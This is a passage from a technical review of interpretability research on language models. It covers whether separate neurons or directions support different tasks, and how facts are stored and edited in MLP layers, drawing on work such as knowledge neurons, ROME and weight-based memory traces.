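They also grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. These groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.12 using word counts and 0.39 using a network that represents whole sentences, compared with 0.78 using neurons. Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after they accounted for text similarity, but the effect was much weaker when they measured that similarity with the sentence network (0.14) than with the other measures (0.38 to 0.47). Similar content may therefore account for part of the overlap. Seven of the nine physical tasks also use the same template with two worked examples, which could make their neurons look more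 alike.

Measuring overlap can also miss similarities between tasks, because circuits with few connections in common can do related work. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared circuits for ten tasks in five models, where each circuit was a set of connections between attention heads and MLP layers. Circuits for grammar and word form shared little with one another or with those for reasoning and factual knowledge. Yet a circuit for one grammatical task did better on other grammatical tasks than on reasoning and factual ones.

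### Languages and school subjects

The answer also depends on which abilities researchers compare. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) measured how much of each neuron's average activation came from each of four kinds of text. A neuron with no preference would get 25% from each. In three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons got more than 60% from one kind when the four kinds were English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. None of the 939,008 neurons did when the four kinds were groups of academic subjects.

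Setting to zero the 2% of neurons most selective for one language, or for code, made the model much worse at predicting that kind of text and on average hardly affected its predictions of other kinds. Removing the neurons most selective for a subject harmed performance on that subject at most 2.4 times as much as performance on the others. Yet a linear classifier could identify the subject from the activations more than 85% of the time, so the activations contained information about the subject even though few if any neurons were dedicated to it.

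Removing the code neurons also lowered accuracy on mathematical word problems written in English, by 16 to 24 points more than removing random neurons did.

Different selection methods may explain why Armstrong and colleagues found no subject neurons while Han and colleagues found separate neurons for formal and social reasoning. Armstrong and colleagues selected the neurons that were most active on a subject's text, and Han and colleagues selected those that most affected the answer. A neuron could be equally active for every question in English but affect only the answers to arithmetic questions.

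### Units for grammatical agreement

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, looked for finer divisions within language. They tested 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights. The units they studied were coordinates of the residual stream rather than MLP neurons. For each phenomenon, they had 1,000 pairs of sentences, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. They used half of the pairs to find the units whose activation differed most reliably between the two kinds of sentence. They then set those units to zero and tested whether the model still preferred the grammatical sentences in the other half.

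| Share of units set to zero | Accuracy lost, selected units | Accuracy lost, random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 points | 0.97 points |
| 1% | 7.61 points | 1.68 points |
| 5% | 15.17 points | 12.72 points |

Removing a random 5% of the units did almost as much harm as removing a selected 5%. One coordinate of the stream can carry part of many features, so removing 5% of the coordinates probably disturbs nearly everything the model does. Guessing would also be right half the time, which limits how much more harm removing the selected units can do.

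The 1% result varied widely between models. Gemma lost 20.91 points and Mistral 12.72, together nearly two thirds of the total loss across the seven models, while DeepSeek lost 0.76. The contrast shrank to 7.88 points against 5.82 when the team set the units to an average value instead of zero. But they used a single average for all units, which may be an unnatural value for many of them.

Different kinds of agreement, such as between subject and verb or between "these" and "books", shared 15% to 23% of their units. Agreement units overlapped only 6% to 8% with those for other phenomena. However, they overlapped 13% with units that responded to an out-of-place word in a grammatical sentence, so some of them may react to anything unexpected. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested the effect of removing each set of units only on its own phenomenon, so the removals don't establish a double dissociation.

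### Separating directions instead of neurons

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue that two functions can be separate even if they use the same neurons. When two neurons represent two features as the perpendicular patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1), removing either neuron harms both features. But rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own coordinate, which can be removed without affecting the other feature.

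If the patterns are instead (1, 0) and (1, 1), they are not perpendicular, so no rotation fully separates them. A general linear map can separate them, because subtracting the second neuron's activation from the first's leaves only the first feature.

Saha and colleagues therefore multiply a layer's activations by a matrix and divide the coordinates into one block for each task and a remainder. They try matrices that only reorder the neurons, matrices that rotate the axes, and general matrices that can also stretch and skew them. To remove a block, they set it to zero and reverse the transformation.

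They score the separation with a double dissociation index. Let s₁ and s₂ be the accuracy each task loses when its own block is removed, and c₁ and c₂ the accuracy it loses when the other task's block is removed. Then

index = max(0, min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂)).

The index is the smaller of the two losses from removing a task's own block, minus the larger of the two losses from removing the other task's block. If the tasks lose 60 and 50 points without their own blocks, and 10 and 5 points without each other's, the index is 0.50 − 0.10, or 0.40. It is high only if removing each block greatly harms its own task and does little harm to the other.

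The team applied this to recurrent networks of 256 neurons, each trained on 11 simple tasks. They compared two tasks that share no computation. In one, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other, it reports which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used the activation function softplus, whose output is always positive, and others used tanh, whose output ranges from −1 to 1.

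| Separation by | Index with softplus | Index with tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, a search for better sets of neurons raised the index only to 0.08. Both kinds of network were more than 95% accurate on every task, so whether the tasks had separate neurons depended on the nonlinearity, not on accuracy. This fits Zhou and Klindt's theorem, in which non-negative activations favour one variable per neuron. Every rotation is a linear map, so the slightly lower score for general maps with softplus means the search did not always find the best map.

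Even flexible maps did not separate tasks that share a computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. The index for these tasks never exceeded about 0.05. In another experiment, tanh networks judged either motion or colour, depending on a cue. The index was near zero for neurons and rotations, and about 0.28 for general maps. Perfect separation would have scored only about 0.37, because the networks were right about 87% of the time and guessing would be right half the time. Random maps with the same amount of stretching scored 0.001.

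In the same networks, activity along one direction accounted for 77% of the variance in the strength of the motion, but removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a point.

### Content and style

Saha and colleagues also tried to separate the content of a picture from its style in vision models. They redrew 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings and learned one block of coordinates for content and another for style. They then found each new picture's 99 nearest neighbours in each block.

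In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, when the blocks came from a general linear map, neighbours in the style block were 16.1 times as likely to share the picture's style as neighbours in the content block. The ratio was 7.2 with a rotation and 1.1 with sets of neurons, where 1 means no separation. The corresponding ratios for content were 5.3, 2.6 and 1.0. After the team shuffled the content and style labels, all the ratios were close to 1. Small language models showed a similar pattern for syntax and meaning.

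These vision and language tests use retrieval, although the paper's abstract calls them ablations. They show how the model arranges information about content and style, but not that removing the content block would impair object recognition and spare judgements of texture. Saha and colleagues name that as the next experiment, and the motion direction is a reason not to assume how it will turn out.

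The failure of single neurons in Swin-Base is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the team used the model's final representation. Unlike the MLP layers that Han and colleagues examined, that representation has no privileged basis.

### How both results can hold

Broad domains may differ in their few most influential neurons, while finer functions share neurons and can be distinguished only as directions. Han and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because the neuron sets for their domains overlap much more when they include less influential neurons, and the study did not test whether directions would separate the tasks better.

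Han and colleagues suggest that models develop separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning because these would otherwise interfere when the same text requires several of them. But separate directions can also prevent interference, at least until the signals pass through a nonlinearity, so avoiding interference is a reason to separate functions, but not necessarily into different neurons.

Shared neurons can also have different effects on different outputs. In *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, Shu (2026) weakened one group of units in a vision transformer. This made one comparison between classes more sensitive to a change in the picture's background and another less sensitive.

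Researchers could settle the question for one model by applying both methods to the same MLP layers and pairs of tasks. The smallest model that Han and colleagues used has 32,768 MLP neurons per layer, so 0.1% is about 33. For each task, researchers would use one set of prompts to find the best 33 neurons and the best 33 directions per layer. They would then fix each at its average while the model answered new prompts with different wording, and calculate the double dissociation index. Random neurons and random directions would provide the baseline.

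If the neurons scored as high as the directions, the two abilities would have separate neurons. If only the directions scored high, the abilities would be separable but share neurons. If neither scored high, the abilities might share a computation, or the search might have failed. Including a pair of abilities that neurons already separate well, such as grammar and arithmetic, would help distinguish the last two explanations.

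## Where facts are stored, 2021 to 2026

A neuron can affect a model's answer about a state capital without storing that fact. *From Observation to Intervention* (Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an activation state, a temporary pattern that normally disappears once the model has processed its input, from parametric knowledge, which training leaves in the weights. Llama can still name Austin as the capital of Texas tomorrow because its weights persist, even though no neuron stays active until then.

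A neuron's outgoing weights have an effect only when the neuron is active, so how much of a fact is lost when one neuron is removed depends on how the layer encodes the question.

### A memory for four facts

Suppose a layer has four neurons, and its outgoing weights hold four facts. Each fact pairs a key k_i, the pattern of activations that a question produces, with a value v_i, the output that leads to the right answer. The simplest way to store the pairs is to add up their products in one matrix of weights:

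W = Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ.

When question j produces key k_j, the layer outputs

W k_j = Σ_i v_i (k_i · k_j).

If every key has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others, k_i · k_j is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so the output is exactly v_j. Both sets of keys below meet these conditions:

| Fact | One-hot key | Spread key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (½, ½, ½, ½) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (½, ½, −½, −½) |
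| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (½, −½, ½, −½) |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (½, −½, −½, ½) |

With one-hot keys, each neuron's outgoing weights hold one value. Deleting the first neuron erases fact 1 and leaves the other three intact. With spread keys, every neuron's outgoing weights mix all four values. Deleting the first neuron lowers k_j · k_j from 1 to ¾ and changes the product of any two different keys from 0 to −¼. The output for question 1 becomes

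0.75v₁ − 0.25v₂ − 0.25v₃ − 0.25v₄.

Every fact survives at 75% strength, with interference of size 25% from each of the others.

An intermediate code uses two neurons per key. The keys for facts 1 and 2 are (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2, and the keys for facts 3 and 4 use the same patterns on the other two neurons. Deleting the first neuron halves the strength of facts 1 and 2 and does not affect facts 3 and 4. Sparser keys make storage more local, so deleting a neuron affects fewer facts but weakens each of them more.

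Two keys, the activation patterns used to look up facts, can share active neurons and still be perpendicular only if some activations are negative. A ReLU layer has no negative activations, so facts whose keys share active neurons interfere with each other unless training adjusts the weights to compensate.

To edit a fact by replacing its value v₁ with v₁*, we add (v₁* − v₁)k₁ᵀ to W. This leaves the other facts unchanged because their keys are perpendicular to k₁. The edit changes the outgoing weights of one neuron if the keys are one-hot, and of all four if the keys are spread. A precise edit is therefore not evidence that a single neuron holds the fact.

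### Reading an MLP layer as a memory

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that each MLP neuron is a small memory. In their account, the neuron's incoming weights are the key, which detects a pattern in the text, and its outgoing weights are the value, which makes certain next words more likely.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" (2021) studied a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia, with 4,096 neurons per feed-forward layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, graduate students read the 25 passages that activated it most and looked for patterns shared by at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly shallow, such as passages ending in "press", while those in the upper layers more often concerned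 a topic, such as television shows. The study did not compare neurons with random directions, and Bolukbasi and colleagues later found that random directions in BERT produced patterns as often as single coordinates did.

To interpret the values, the team converted each neuron's outgoing weights into a ranking of possible next words. In the upper layers, the top-ranked word matched the actual next word in the neuron's most activating passage up to 3.5% of the time, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most neurons had no such match.

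A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the whole layer's top word did not match the top word of any single neuron. When it did match, it was often a very common word such as "the" or "of". The key–value formula describes the layer exactly, but these results suggest that answers usually come from many neurons together.

### Knowledge neurons

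In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the neurons behind individual facts. They gave BERT sentences with a missing word, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and scored each MLP neuron by integrated gradients, a method that Arora and colleagues later replaced. Because they integrated from an activation of zero, the score approximates how much the probability of the right answer falls when that neuron alone is set to zero.

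Dai and colleagues used several wordings of each fact, because high-scoring neurons might respond to the wording rather than the fact. For each wording they kept neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum, then kept only those that most wordings shared. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. The team adjusted the filter until the average was between two and five, so the average is weak evidence of how BERT stores facts. The overlaps between facts are more informative, since two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts about different relations.

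Setting the activations of a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31.17%. These are relative changes, so a probability of 50% would fall to about 35%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. But the suppression test is partly circular, because the scoring method had selected neurons whose removal lowers the right answer's probability.

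A more independent test used new sentences from the web. A fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer (Ireland and Dublin, for example), with the answer hidden, and 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only the subject.

Dai and colleagues also edited facts by subtracting the old answer's word vector from the neurons' outgoing weights and adding eight times the new answer's. The new answer became BERT's first choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. This shows that the neurons are active for the right questions and can influence the answer, but not that they held the old answer, because the edit writes the new word into them directly.

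### Tracing a fact through GPT

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used whole patterns of activation, rather than single neurons, as keys. To find where a model recalls a fact, they developed causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal. The second adds random noise to the tokens of the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually stops the model from predicting "Seattle". The third keeps the noise but restores one internal state from the first run, and the rise in the probability of "Seattle" measures that state's effect.

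Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15 for the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers recall facts about the subject and that attention later copies them to the end of the sentence.

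Tracing restores activations, so it doesn't test where the weights store anything. The team therefore also changed the weights, with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats a layer's outgoing weights W as a linear memory. The key k* is the average pattern of activations at the end of the subject's name, and an optimisation finds a value v* that makes the model give the new answer. The edited weights are

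W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*),

where C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records how the layer's neurons are active together. Multiplying the edited weights by k* gives exactly v*. For the four-fact memory C is the identity matrix, so the formula reduces to the simple edit. In a real layer keys overlap, and C⁻¹ steers the change away from patterns that other text commonly uses.

The team tested edits on 7,500 false statements (percentage of cases):

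| Edit to GPT-2 XL | New answer beats the true one | The same, reworded | Similar subjects keep their true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| Ordinary training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model also described him as a physician in other contexts, but its description of the physicist Robert Millikan did not change. Editing a few knowledge neurons barely worked, while changing the response to a whole pattern of neuron activity worked almost every time. This supports the view that the key used to look up a fact is spread across many neurons rather than held in a few, although the two methods also differ in how they choose the new value.

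### Edits that work in the wrong layer

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing results barely help predict whether an edit to a fact will succeed. The test used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits, and near zero at most other layers. The correlation should be positive if tracing finds where facts are stored, since edits should work best there. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

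ROME's average success exceeded 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variance for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little for other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tests, the choice of layer accounted for an average of 58.5% of the variance in editing success, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most, though still little, when the edit had to restore the right answer to a prompt with a noisy subject, as tracing itself does.

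An edit can work in a layer that doesn't store the fact because every layer adds its output to the same running total. Suppose layer 18 adds 5 points in favour of "Seattle". An edit to layer 6 that adds 10 points for "Paris" changes the answer, although the weights that favour "Seattle" are unchanged. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP layer could hold any fact, so the success of such edits counts more against their use of tracing to choose a layer than against their view of MLP layers as memories. Hase and colleagues still regard tracing as evidence of where activations carry a fact.

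### Facts or patterns of words

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, argue that the methods find something less than knowledge. They applied the knowledge-neuron method to grammar, using sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" must agree with a noun. In BERT, the method identified one neuron for the singular words and another for the plural ones. Suppressing these neurons shifted the words' probabilities but rarely changed which word was more probable, and they found the same weakness in edits to facts.

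Niu and colleagues also proposed stricter tests of editing. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". If an edit changes what a dentist does about a toothache, the change should also apply to "tooth pain". The editing method ROME failed both tests. They conclude that MLP layers store links between words, which they call "token expression patterns", rather than knowledge.

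One reply is that the weights still store a link between words. Meng and colleagues had acknowledged that ROME edits an association in only one direction, so the reverse association needs its own edit. A model that stores the two directions separately would fail the reversal test even if the edit had correctly located one of them. Finding grammar with the same method isn't evidence against stored facts either, because a layer could store both. The objection is stronger against calling these links "knowledge", if knowing a fact means being able to use it however someone phrases the question.

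Another defence is that the evidence for MLP storage doesn't depend on any one method. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) cites successful edits from many groups, and studies in which the number of facts a trained model stores grows with its size at the best rate theory allows. But the edits have the weakness Hase and colleagues identified, and the capacity studies measure how much a model stores rather than which neurons store it.

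### Neurons that route

In April 2026, Balogh (2026) offered a different explanation for knowledge neurons in *Darkness Visible*, a study of GPT-2 Small. Balogh analysed the last of the model's 12 MLP layers and identified 27 of that layer's 3,072 neurons as a routing circuit. Some of these neurons push the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "in", others suppress wrong candidates, and others track how predictable the text is.

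Balogh then applied the scoring method of Dai and colleagues to this layer on 20 factual prompts. On average, 7.3 of each prompt's 20 highest-scoring neurons belonged to the routing circuit, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of these neurons appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 prompts, whereas neurons that stored particular facts should differ between "Paris" and "Jupiter". Setting the top 20 to zero raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8.0 percentage points, and raised it for 17 of the 20 prompts. Balogh concludes that the neurons route information from earlier parts of the model and do not store facts.

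The comparison with chance exaggerates the overlap, as Balogh acknowledges, because routing neurons influence almost every answer and any measure of influence will rank them highly. The rise of 8.0 points is also hard to reconcile with the scoring method, because under that method, removing a high-scoring neuron on its own lowers the probability of the right answer. Removing 20 together could still raise that probability if they interact strongly, or if the ranking included neurons with large negative effects, which the threshold in the original method would have excluded. The original method also kept only about four neurons per fact, after comparing several wordings.

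Setting the neurons to zero instead of their average values may also have caused part of the rise, because several are active for more than three quarters of all tokens and push the output towards common words by a nearly constant amount.

The study covers one small model, 20 prompts and a single layer. Meng and colleagues had located factual recall in the middle layers of GPT models, so finding little storage in the last layer doesn't contradict their result. Balogh accepts that middle MLP layers promote correct answers, and leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts.

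### Searching the weights for a memory trace

The methods of Dai, Meng and Balogh all start from activations. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, start from the weights and borrow the neuroscientists' term for the physical trace of a memory. They require a trace to meet four criteria:

- Specificity: it affects the target, such as pictures of cats, and nothing else.
- Reactivation: it reproduces the internal activity that the trained network has for the target.
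- Sufficiency: adding it to a network without the memory supplies the memory.
- Necessity: subtracting it from the trained network removes the memory.

Let X be a layer's inputs for the target and Y its inputs for everything else. The trace T is a matrix of the same size as the layer's weights W. It should respond to X as W does and not respond to Y, so the method minimises

‖(T − W)X‖² + ‖TY‖².

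Setting the derivative to zero gives

T = W A (A + B)⁻¹, with A = XXᵀ and B = YYᵀ.

If the inverse does not exist, the formula uses a generalised inverse instead. In the four-fact memory, with fact 1 as the target, A is k₁k₁ᵀ and A + B is the identity matrix, so T is exactly v₁k₁ᵀ. The formula recovers the fact's part of the weights whether one neuron or all four carry the fact. If the inputs for different memories overlap, the formula can only divide the weights between those memories in proportion.

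In a ResNet-18 trained on ten classes of photographs, subtracting one class's trace made the network unable to recognize that class but largely preserved its recognition of the others. On a score that compares the result with a network retrained without the class, where 1 is best, the method reached 0.930 at full strength and 0.984 at the best of several strengths. The best existing method tested reached 0.956.

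Kwon and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 1B after it had learned a set of invented facts. Subtracting the trace of the facts to be forgotten lowered a measure of word-for-word memorisation from 1.0 to 0.028, while the best competing method lowered it to 0.095. On a privacy test, the subtraction method scored 0.645, well below the best competitor's 0.955.

Relative to the original weights, the traces were largest in the attention weights that determine which tokens the model reads from and in the MLP weights that compute the gate. Subtracting the trace from only these weights worked about as well overall as subtracting it everywhere, and the method failed when these weights were left out. *The AI Hippocampus*, a survey of memory in language models (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes two main hypotheses about where knowledge resides, one emphasising MLP layers and the other attention.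 The traces do not fit either hypothesis neatly, and they are not concentrated in the outgoing MLP weights that ROME edits.

However, the method may remove access to a memory rather than the memory itself. Subtracting the trace for cats from the first layer hides cats from the rest of the network, so the network would fail to recognize them no matter where its knowledge of them is stored. Subtracting a trace from the attention weights that find the relevant words in a question could also block access to a memory without removing it.

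### What would show storage

To show that certain weights store a fact, an experimenter would need evidence that those weights are necessary, sufficient and specific, and would have to rule out a backup copy of the fact elsewhere in the model. The cleanest test is to teach a model an invented fact and save its weights from before and after. The chosen weights are necessary if returning them to their old values removes the fact, sufficient if copying only them into the earlier model adds it, and specific if everything else the model knows stays the same, including other facts about the same subject.

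If a model stores a fact in two places, deleting one copy may leave the fact intact and make that copy look unnecessary, as with duplicate neurons in image networks. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) describes earlier work that found "degenerate" knowledge neurons, separate groups that can each express the same fact. It recommends searching with several wordings in several languages, because a single wording may give inaccurate locations. Testing with varied wordings would also help to reveal a copy that survives a deletion. No method yet meets the whole standard because, according to Salehjahromi and colleagues, nobody can delete one association from a language model without changing related knowledge.

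Meeting the first three conditions with activations instead of weights does not show where a fact is stored. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports "entity cells" in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B, neurons that respond selectively to one person or thing. Suppressing an entity's cells made the model lose facts specifically about that entity, and activating a single cell was often enough for the model to recall them. The paper describes the cells as access points. A person's birthplace and profession could both be stored in later layers that respond to the cell, so suppressing the cell would make both unavailable without erasing either. Showing that particular weights store the birthplace would require changing those weights in a way that removes the birthplace but leaves the profession.
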